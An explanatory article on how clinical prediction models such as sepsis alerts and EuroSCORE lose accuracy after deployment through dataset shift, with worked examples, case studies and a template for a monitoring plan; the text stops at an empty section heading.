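# Monitoring and maintaining predictive models after deployment in health and wellbeing

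## How a deployed predictive model works and why it can decay

A predictive model in health care is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a person to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Hospitals use these models to estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), death after surgery or readmission. Family doctors use them to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, and some glucose-tracking apps use them to warn users before their glucose reaches a dangerous level. The models range from short regression equations to large neural networks. All of them are based on records of past patients, so their accuracy depends on how closely today's patients and care resemble those in the records.

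The resemblance weakens over time as populations age, laboratories replace equipment and treatments improve. Monitoring means checking a deployed model's predictions against what happens to patients. Maintenance means adjusting, replacing or withdrawing the model when its predictions go wrong. Both depend on knowing how the model gets from data to a clinical decision, because it can fail in one respect while looking sound in another.

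### From patient records to an alert

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to sell hospitals a model that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 48 hours. The company is the developer, meaning that it builds the model and controls its design and updates. It collects records of past admissions, each with a set of inputs (age, heart rate, temperature, blood results) and a label, which records whether sepsis followed. It trains the model by adjusting the model's parameters until the predicted risks fit the labels as closely as possible. The company then tests the model on records it kept out of training, is satisfied with the result, and releases it.

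A hospital buys the model and becomes its deployer, the organisation that uses it on real people. Every hour, the hospital's software reads each patient's latest inputs and computes a risk. If the risk is 20% or more, a nurse gets an alert, examines the patient, takes blood and calls a doctor, who decides whether to start antibiotics.

The 20% is the threshold, and choosing it is a medical judgement. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that any threshold implies a relative weight for two kinds of error. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. At 20%, the hospital in the example accepts up to four.

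As is usual, the company supplies a locked model, whose parameters stay fixed until someone deliberately releases a new version. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers commonly fit a model once, to a single dataset, and revise it rarely and at arbitrary times. Locking is useful because two patients with the same inputs get the same risk estimate whatever the date, and the ward uses the version that the hospital tested, but a locked model cannot adjust to changes in the patients or their care.

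The hospital also does not find out quickly that something has changed. The label for this morning's prediction does not exist until the 48 hours have passed, and it may not reach a database until someone codes the diagnosis weeks after discharge. For a prediction of ten-year heart risk, the wait is ten years. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that labels after deployment are often late, expensive or missing.

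### Measuring performance

Suppose the hospital does obtain the labels for 1,000 patients. To keep the arithmetic short, the model in this example gives only three risks. The last column covers another 1,000 patients with the same mix of inputs, five years later.

| Predicted risk | Alert? | Patients | Sepsis, year of release | Sepsis, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | 500 | 10 | 5 |
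| 10% | No | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| 30% | Yes | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| All | | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

In the year of release, 60 of the 100 patients who developed sepsis had set off an alert, which gives a sensitivity of 60%. Of the 900 who did not develop it, 760 set off no alert, which gives a specificity of 84%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right, which was 60 of 200, or 30%. Van Calster and colleagues consider this measure more relevant to the clinician because it is calculated from the alerts, whereas sensitivity and specificity are calculated from outcomes that nobody knows when the alert sounds.

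Discrimination is the model's ability to rank people who have the outcome above those who do not. Measuring it does not require choosing a threshold. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also known as the c-statistic. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who developed sepsis and one who did not, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the patient with sepsis, with ties counting as half. The table contains 90,000 such pairs, and the model ranks 71,000 of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.79, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

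Calibration concerns the size of the risks. Of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 60 developed sepsis, which is exactly 30%, and the other rows agree just as well. A common summary is the ratio of observed to expected cases. The predicted risks add up to 100 expected cases, and 100 occurred, so the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average. (An average over everyone can still hide an error in one group of patients, which matters for fairness.)

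In the last column, infection control has improved, and half as many patients develop sepsis at every level of predicted risk. The AUC barely changes, from 0.79 to 0.77, so a manager who watched only the AUC would see little wrong. Sensitivity is still 60%, but the ratio of observed to expected cases has dropped to 0.5, and the positive predictive value has halved to 15%. The software still sends 200 alerts, but they are for patients whose true risk is now below the 20% at which the hospital chose to act, so none of them should be sent. There are now almost six false alarms for each true one, where the hospital had been willing to accept four.

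The AUC does not reflect this because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would not change the AUC, but clinicians following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk of cancer.

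A comparison of two British heart-risk models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, shows the same problem at a realistic scale. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes their validation in two million patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a ten-year risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A calibration error changes who gets treated when a fixed threshold triggers care. It matters less when a clinic uses the predictions only to order a waiting list and sees the first fifty people whatever their scores.

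### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe the data that a model meets as a joint distribution, P(X, Y). X stands for the inputs and Y for the label, here 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. The distribution gives the probability of meeting a patient with a particular set of inputs and a particular outcome, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

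A risk model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and the one in use. It is usually called drift when it develops over time. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) distinguish three cases by which factor of the joint distribution changes and which stays the same.

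In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome for given inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, developers may train a model on elderly patients and a clinic may then use it on younger ones. A 40-year-old with given blood results has the same risk as before, but the clinic sees more 40-year-olds. If the model predicted the right risk for every combination of inputs, its predictions would stay right. Statisticians call this strong calibration, and the 2024 guidance on performance measures treats it as practically unachievable. A real model may slightly overestimate risk for younger patients and slightly underestimate it for older ones, and these errors may cancel out on average until the mix of ages changes.

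The AUC can also change under covariate shift even when nothing is wrong with the model. When patients are more alike, their predicted risks are closer together, which makes the patients harder to rank. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Greater similarity among the new patients explained about a third of the fall.

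**Label shift** means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as an example. People with flu have much the same symptoms in October as in January, but more people have flu in January. A pure label shift changes calibration and positive predictive value. It doesn't change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, because these depend on how the model's scores are distributed among the sick and among the well, and those distributions stay the same.

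Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Suppose a model moves from a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis to one where 20% do, a case that Guan and colleagues mention. The overall odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A predicted risk of 10% then corresponds to a true risk of 20%, and a predicted risk of 30% to a true risk of 49%.

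**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same inputs now go with a different risk. It can happen when a new clinical guideline changes which patients receive a diagnosis, or when care improves, as in the last column of the table. Concept drift can worsen any performance measure. If risk falls in roughly the same proportion for everyone, the ranking stays largely intact but the calibration fails. If one input stops predicting risk, for example because a new drug removes the danger from a once deadly condition, the ranking gets worse as well.

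These types of change overlap. A change in prevalence also alters P(Y | X), as the calculation above shows, and Dolin and colleagues list changes in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift. In practice, several types of change usually occur together. The distinction is still useful for monitoring because a hospital has the inputs immediately and can detect a change in P(X) within days, but it needs outcome labels to confirm a change in P(Y | X).

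### Why a test before release cannot settle later performance

Developers test their models through internal validation, which uses patients from the same population as the training data, or external validation, which uses patients from another place or a later period. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that a single external validation is only a snapshot and isn't enough to call a model "validated".

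In one example, a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on a random sample of images kept out of training. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics and hospital details, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, the AUC dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the network's apparent skill had come from how the hospitals handled the patients. Testing on the random sample could not reveal this because those images came from the same scanners and reflected the same hospital practices as the training images.

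Testing a model in many places shows how much its performance varies. Researchers checked one model of death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. From the spread of results, they estimated that in a new setting the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a favourable average how well the model will perform for its own patients.

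Every test uses data from the past. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years will match the middle of the period, so it is already out of date when it is released. A model that works can also reduce its own later accuracy, because clinicians who act on its warnings prevent some of the events it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues say that good, consistent results from tens of recent, varied settings would be reassuring, but would not guarantee that the model will work in the next hospital or the next year.

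### The case of EuroSCORE

A well-known example of decay comes from heart surgery. EuroSCORE, published in 1999, estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation from factors such as age, kidney function and the urgency of surgery. Surgeons used it to advise patients, and hospitals used it to benchmark their results. Its data came from patients who had surgery by the end of 1995.

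Van Calster and colleagues summarise how the logistic version, which gives a percentage risk, performed across 317,292 operations in a British and Irish database. Between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

Patients were getting older and sicker (covariate shift), which raised the predictions, while surgery was getting safer (concept drift), which reduced deaths. Hickey fitted a version of the model whose coefficients could change over time and found that the intercept, which sets the baseline risk, fell steadily. The effect of an urgent operation stayed about the same, while poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assumed. A change mostly in the baseline would explain why the model still ranked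 patients well by risk. The gap between predicted and actual mortality was also wide among the oldest patients. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which follows a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, reports that mortality among people aged 80 and over fell from 8.9% to 4.4% while their mean predicted risk rose from 14.2% to 15.0%.

The team that built the original model measured its decay while developing a replacement. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) reports data on 22,381 patients who had surgery at 154 hospitals in 43 countries during twelve weeks of 2010. The old logistic model predicted that 7.57% would die, but 3.9% did, although its AUC was still 0.79. Judged against those predictions, a surgical unit with average results would have appeared to have about half the expected deaths. The replacement, EuroSCORE II, came 13 years after the original and predicted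 3.95% mortality in a test sample where 4.18% died.

Risk scores for operations other than heart surgery can also drift. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) reports that SORT, a British score of this kind, ranked patients by risk better than the other scores in one comparison (an AUC of 0.92) but drifted towards overestimating risk.

EuroSCORE II has calibration problems of its own, and the model's age may not be the main cause. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, followed it through 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Its quarterly AUC stayed between 0.82 and 0.89, but it overestimated deaths in every quarter, with a ratio of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95. Performance changed little over the seven years, which suggests that the model fitted Dutch surgery poorly from the start. Among patients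 having repeat heart operations, *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* found 46% more deaths than EuroSCORE II predicted. Scaling down all the predicted risks would therefore improve calibration for the Dutch hospitals but worsen it for the repeat patients.

Royal Papworth Hospital in England, which maintains EuroSCORE, accepts that the score needs recalibrating again. According to the EuroSCORE website, this is because patients and surgical technique have changed. A third version is in development, but as of July 2026 the current calculator was still EuroSCORE II, which is based on data from 2010.

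## How patients, behaviour, measurement and care change after release

In 1999, a maintainer of EuroSCORE could have listed older patients and safer surgery as likely changes, though nobody could have said when they would make its predictions inaccurate. A hospital can use such a list, made before launch, to decide which figures to record from the first day and which departments to ask for advance notice of changes.

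One way to list possible changes is to go through the model's inputs, and then its label, and ask what could change each one. In the sepsis example from the previous section, temperature readings depend on the thermometers and on how often nurses use them. Blood results depend on the laboratory's equipment and on which patients doctors choose to test. The label depends on whoever codes the diagnosis after discharge. Each entry in the list should name the person who will hear of a change first. A laboratory manager, for instance, usually knows about a new analyser well before the data team notices odd values.

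Published checklists help a team consider changes it would not think of itself. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues list changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, which accompanied a 2021 letter to a medical journal. They advise hospitals to set up a committee that reviews the list periodically, and to give frontline staff a way to report changes the committee would miss. Some of this information can come from the makers of health datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), which sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, asks them to document any known or expected changes in the population, in medical practice, and in the devices and software that collect the data.

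The list should separate change over time from differences between places, which *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) calls "temporal drift" and "setting drift". Finlayson's checklist includes a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one. That drop shows what happens when a model moves to another hospital, but not how quickly its performance would have declined at the first. To estimate change over time, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 who did not.

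### Who the patients are

The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital populations within weeks. Many US hospitals were then using the Epic Sepsis Model, supplied by the medical-records company Epic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in four health systems. From three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. At the earlier rate of alerts per patient, 6,634 patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day.

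Much of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left inpatients sicker on average, and a sepsis model should give sicker people higher scores. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures cannot show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. The figures do show that the work of answering alerts can grow sharply even if a model performs as designed. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues report no such pause at the other three systems in the study. Even a correct alert could have been of limited use, since many hospitals had designed their response to it for bacterial sepsis.

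Other models had no such surge during the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models of sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records up to 2021. The AUCs did not differ significantly between years, and alerts did not rise sharply. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the models' usefulness for decisions did not change significantly for any of the three.

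The labels may partly explain the difference between the conditions. The German team took its sepsis and delirium labels from discharge codes, which depend on coding habits, and its kidney labels from clinical criteria. It also removed some inputs before training, including certain laboratory tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients, and this removal may have made the models more stable. The study simulated deployment on stored data, so no ward staff responded to the alerts.

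### How people behave

Patients' behaviour also changes, sometimes for only a day. The Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses another Epic model to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded 2.9 million of its predictions over eight months and matched them to official records of severe weather. During heat waves, storms and flash floods, the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points from a usual 18.8%. The AUC, only 0.65 on ordinary days, fell by up to 0.08. A clinic could foresee this kind of change and record severe weather alongside the model's performance figures, so that staff don't mistake a temporary drop for a lasting one.

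In the same records, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model had predicted 31.7%. Women's health accounted for 42% of evening appointments, compared with 6% at other times. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error barely affected the overall figures, but it would affect them more if the clinics extended their evening hours.

News can alter who seeks care. Finlayson and colleagues mention the "Angelina Jolie effect", in which publicity about the actress led more people to refer themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer. People who seek care after a news story may have fewer symptoms than earlier patients, so a model that uses referral as a predictor of higher risk could overestimate their risk.

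Google Flu Trends, an older example of a service that depended on public behaviour, estimated the amount of flu in the United States from people's Google searches. Someone who has read an alarming article about flu may type much the same words as someone who has it, so searches can rise even when flu does not. According to Finlayson's team, the service also relied too heavily on simple seasonal patterns and made too little use of other public data. Its estimates grew steadily worse until they greatly exceeded the true level of flu, and it completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

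Hospitals also respond to incentives. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Patients had not become that much sicker in that time. A model trained on the old labels would have appeared to miss many cases, while one trained on the new labels would have learned a broader definition of the disease.

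### How things are measured and recorded

A well-documented measurement change occurred at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict whether a chronically ill patient will be admitted to hospital within a year, and nurses follow up every six months to two years, depending on the prediction. Its team trained the model in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019, tested it on data from the following year, and set up monitoring of the inputs when the model went into use.

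In mid-2023 the monitoring system flagged a shift in one input, the patient's latest value for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. An investigation traced the shift to March 2023, when Clalit switched centrally to a new LDH test kit. The distribution of values moved gradually over the next 18 months, as one would expect when each patient's old value stays in place until their next blood test. A check for a sudden jump in March could easily have missed the shift.

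Noori and colleagues, who describe the case, report a simulation in which Clalit's team ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By 18 months, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score that was off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% would have had one that was off by more than one percentage point. For most patients, such an error would hardly change the date of a nurse's visit. The case is good evidence that monitoring inputs can reveal a change long before one-year outcomes are available. It provides little evidence that such changes are dangerous, although the same shift in an input that the model relied on more heavily could have changed the scores much more.

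A new test can also change what a result means. Older troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle, were rarely positive except during a heart attack. Newer high-sensitivity tests are also positive in various other conditions, so a model that treats any detectable troponin as a sign of a heart attack will raise more false alarms after the laboratory switches to the newer test.

Changes in record-keeping tend to be more abrupt and to affect many inputs at once. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In 2015, US hospitals switched from its ninth revision, which has about 13,000 codes, to its tenth, which has about 68,000. An analysis cited in Finlayson's checklist examined insurance claims from more than 18 million adults and found that one in six diagnostic categories became at least 20% more or less common at the moment of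 the switch.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) measured how the switch affected predictions of death in hospital. They used the records of more than 40,000 patients at one US medical centre, trained separate models for each year from 2008 to 2019, and tested every model on every year. They also compared the distribution of the data between years, without using any model's results. Both comparisons split the years into two groups, roughly before and after the new codes. The transition coincided with worse predictions, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters to soften the effect. Most of the inputs were diagnosis and procedure codes, so a model based on vital signs would probably have been affected less. Each year could also be off by one because of the way the database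 hides admission dates.

A change of software can have a similar effect. Finlayson's team also describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and worked well until the hospital replaced its data management system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and the model's accuracy dropped suddenly. Researchers restored it by changing how they fed the data to the model. The patients had not changed, so checking their ages or diagnoses would not have revealed the cause.

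### How care is given

Better treatment usually makes a model overestimate risk, as it did for EuroSCORE. Heart-risk models in England show the same pattern outside surgery. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis that found these models became markedly miscalibrated over time and attributed this mainly to the wider use of statins, which lower cholesterol. Maintainers can anticipate such a change because new guidelines and drug approvals are public long before they affect ten-year outcomes.

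Changes in the routine of care are harder to spot. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the presence of a recent test is itself informative. In one study on Finlayson's list, the timing of the order mattered more to a prediction model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital adds such a test to a standard package for every admission, the model may predict a higher risk for patients nobody is worried about.

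The reverse error occurred in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. A model there called BEACON warns of circulatory failure using blood lactate and other inputs. Noori and colleagues examined its predictions for patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have mistaken the falling score for a sign of recovery, when it mostly reflected an old test.

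BEACON's developers suspected this problem and tested for it before release, but found only a minor effect. Their analysis left out the moments when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem arises. The Bern figures compare moments within a three-month period, so they do not measure drift. But they suggest that a drop in the number of lactate tests the unit orders, for example to save money, is a change worth monitoring, because scores would fall while patients stayed just as ill.

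### Which changes matter most

The cases so far are weak evidence of which kind of change does the most damage in everyday use, because people write up the striking ones. Kopanitsa (2026) studied this question in *Validation is not enough* by following four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the systems' parameters, input definitions or thresholds during that time.

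Kopanitsa compared four systems' validation results with their results in the first six months of use and in the period after that. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours and made 1.24 million predictions. System B predicted sepsis, System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

| System | Measure | Validation | First six months | Later |
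|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | AUC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome after scan | AUC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. It comes from a regression of actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predicted differences between patients are too large. System A's later slope was 0.71, so if its predictions gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the real ratio was about five. The calibration intercept also fell in all four systems, from about 0 to between −0.17 and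 −0.41. A negative intercept normally means that a model overestimates risk overall.

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened first. During the first six months, their AUCs stayed within the margin of error of the validation results, while their calibration slopes had already dropped well below 1. A team that checked only the AUC would have noticed the decline months late. System C changed in the same order, but more slowly. System D's AUC, however, fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when its slope was still statistically compatible with 1, and by another 0.04 later. Kopanitsa's summary that calibration changed "earlier and more consistently" is therefore fair as an average over the four systems, but a hospital should not assume it holds for an imaging model.

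To find which changes accompanied the decline, Kopanitsa then used regressions to relate each system's calibration slope to several indicators over time. Missing inputs had the most consistent link. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing, with standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42. Late data showed a similar link in every system except C. Changes in patient demographics had coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06, none distinguishable from zero. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems and left out each one in turn, data-handling indicators explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for patient-mix indicators.

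In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and unfinished notes. The German models may have looked steadier partly because they were tested on stored records, which include results that would have reached the ward too late for a live prediction.

The findings are limited to one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a software upgrade caused the missing data. The associations do not establish cause, since a third factor could have increased both missing inputs and miscalibration over two years. Broad measures of age or diagnosis may also be too crude to detect a change in patients that mattered. Clinicians were acting on the predictions, which can alter the outcomes used to check them.

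The order of events is also uncertain. Kopanitsa reports that missing and late data rose either before calibration worsened or at the same time, and only an earlier rise would give a warning. But a hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, whereas the labels for System C took two to eight weeks. Tracking missing inputs takes little effort and is worthwhile even if they are only one of several causes of worsening calibration.

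### Wearables, mood and models of one person

The same four kinds of change affect consumer devices and wellbeing apps, but developers have less control over them. People replace their trackers, wear them loosely or stop wearing them. A manufacturer's software update can change how a device converts movement into steps without the wearer noticing. The app's developer then receives a different step count for the same walk. Recording the device model and software version with every reading lets the developer trace such a change later.

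*AI Health Coach Prototype and Personalized Pathophysiological Hypotheses* (Mirat, 2026) gives a rare account of such a model over time. Mirat, an independent researcher with chronic pain in the face, knee and arm, built the system and is its only patient. Each day it gives a green, orange or red warning of a pain flare, based on strains such as computer use and step count. The inputs compare the strain of recent days with the average over several weeks.

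The training data came from 28 months with a single wristband. On days held back from those months, the models separated days of clearly high pain from days of clearly low pain with AUCs of 0.93 for the face, 0.78 for the knee and 0.82 for the arm. Mirat applied the models to the next ten months, from September 2025 to July 2026. The warnings did worse, although the predicted probabilities still rose before flares. Mirat offers two explanations, the complications of real use and a genuine change in how strain relates to pain, but the data are not enough to tell them apart. The knee result is less independent than the others because Mirat replaced one of that model's inputs after seeing how it had performed in the new months.

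An older part of the same record, from 2016 to 2023, illustrates the measurement problem because it combines data from three successive fitness trackers, with phone apps filling some of the gaps. Mirat had to convert the step counts to a common scale by comparing periods when two sources overlapped, and cycling still registered as steps. Someone who changes tracker could make the same comparison by wearing both devices for a week or two. One patient's record is not enough to estimate how often personal models decay, but a model fitted to one person has no data from other patients to average out the effects of a new job, a new desk or a recovery.

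Recovery also caused problems in a trial at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, where a model used the pulse signal from a wearable sensor to detect severe tetanus in 15 patients. Noori and colleagues report that alerts increased as patients got worse but stayed frequent as they recovered. More than 70% of the patients in the training data came from studies that stopped recording the signal after the fifth day in hospital, while recovery from tetanus can take weeks or months. A model can therefore receive unfamiliar data when patients move to another stage of the illness, even if there is no change in who is admitted.

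In a large study, *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) trained a model of depression severity on inpatients at one German hospital and tested it on nine other European samples. The model used five facts about each person, including personality scores and a rating of daily functioning. The correlation between predicted and actual severity ranged from 0.48 in a sample of the general population to 0.73 among inpatients in ordinary care. This is encouraging evidence that a simple model can work in new places. It does not show whether the model would still work in the same clinic five years later, so it would not support an app developer's claim that a model is stable over time.

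Classifiers that infer low mood from phone use or social-media posts have further weaknesses because of the data they use. A new keyboard alters typing speed. Slang changes, and changes to a social network's rules or layout affect what people post there. Someone who starts working from home will travel less without being any more depressed. The labels often come from a questionnaire that users fill in themselves, and those who keep answering after six months may differ from those who stop. How much each of these matters will depend on the app, so its developer needs to record them from the start and periodically repeat the questionnaire with a new group of users.

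### A list to start from

The table lists the changes described above. A maintainer can delete the rows that do not apply to a model and name a contact for each of the rest.

| Source of change | Early sign | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients:** sicker or healthier people arrive | Alerts per 100 patients; age and type of admission | Staff workload changes at once; calibration and AUC may change |
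| **Patients:** the same people enter another stage of illness | Alerts that continue while patients improve | False alarms during recovery |
| **Behaviour:** weather or news alters who attends | Number of bookings and self-referrals; a calendar of events | Worse ranking or calibration, often temporary |
| **Behaviour:** payment rules reward certain diagnoses | Sudden jump in one diagnosis; notice from the billing office | The label changes meaning, so measured performance moves although patients have not changed |
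| **Measurement:** new test kit, scanner or sensor | Gradual or sudden shift in one input; notice from the laboratory or supplier | Wrong scores, by an amount that depends on the weight of the input |
| **Measurement:** wearable replaced or its software updated | New device or version number; different readings from two devices worn together | Too many or too few warnings |
| **Recording:** new diagnosis codes or records system | Unknown codes; several inputs that shift on the same day | Abrupt loss of accuracy |
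| **Recording:** inputs arrive late or not at all | Share of missing inputs; delay between measurement and prediction | Poor calibration, often followed by a lower AUC |
| **Care:** treatment improves | New guideline or drug; fewer outcomes than predicted | Overestimated risk and more false alarms |
| **Care:** staff order a test more or less often | Tests per patient per day; age of the latest result | False alarm or false reassurance |
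| **Personal models:** new job, routine or treatment | The user's own report; unusual activity levels | Warnings that no longer match the person's symptoms |

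## Setting up monitoring and telling drift from chance

Once a hospital has listed the likely changes, it has to decide what to count, how often to check, and how large a change should prompt action. It should write these decisions down before the model goes live, because a team that sets its limits after a bad month can easily choose limits that make that month count as normal.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that warns nurses when a patient is likely to need intensive care. The hospital admits 2,000 patients a month, and 5% of them, or 100, deteriorate. In testing, the model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

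### Writing the plan

A monitoring plan starts with a baseline, which is a record of normal performance. Published validation results are not enough, because they describe other hospitals' patients. The hospital can run the model on its own stored records, but these include results that would have arrived too late for a live prediction. Figures from the first months of live use avoid that problem, but they may already reflect some decline. In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration slopes fell below their validation values within six months, so a baseline from those months would have included that loss. Keeping all three sets of figures is safest.

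The plan then lists the measures, from those available the same day to those that need outcomes. The limits shown are examples, and each hospital would have to set its own.

| Measure | Review | Investigate if | Pause the alerts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Daily | The share doubles from its baseline | A data feed that the model depends on has stopped |
| Alerts per 100 patients | Daily | A control chart signals | Nurses cannot answer alerts in the agreed time |
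| Share of alerts that staff act on | Monthly | The share falls by a quarter | Staff report that wrong alerts are delaying care |
| Observed cases divided by expected cases | Monthly | A cumulative sum signals | The whole 95% interval is below 0.5 or above 2 |
| Sensitivity | Monthly | A cumulative sum signals | The whole 95% interval is below 65% |
| AUC and calibration slope | Every six months | The 95% interval excludes the baseline value | Clinicians reviewing the cases judge the ranking unsafe |

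The third row covers how staff respond to the tool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends tracking whether clinicians engage with a tool and act on its recommendations, since even an accurate model has no effect if they ignore it. A drop in their responses can also be an early sign of a fault, because nurses may notice, weeks before the outcomes reach a database, that alerts no longer fit their patients.

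In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 publications on monitoring methods and found few arguments for preferring one measure to another. One publication divided the positive predictive value by the prevalence of the outcome, a ratio called lift, because the predictive value falls when a condition becomes rarer. But lift can hide a real problem: in the earlier sepsis example, it would have stayed at 3 after infection control improved, although the alerts no longer met the hospital's threshold for action.

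The review interval should depend on how quickly a fault could hurt someone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which covers AI systems in general, recommends more frequent and more detailed monitoring of riskier systems. It also recommends resetting alarm limits at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as a model update. But if a team centres its limits on the latest quarter each time, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline and never sets off an alarm. Plotting the original limits alongside the new ones prevents this.

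Finally, the plan names who investigates an alarm and who may switch the model off, including at night, because a limit is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it.

### How many outcomes it takes

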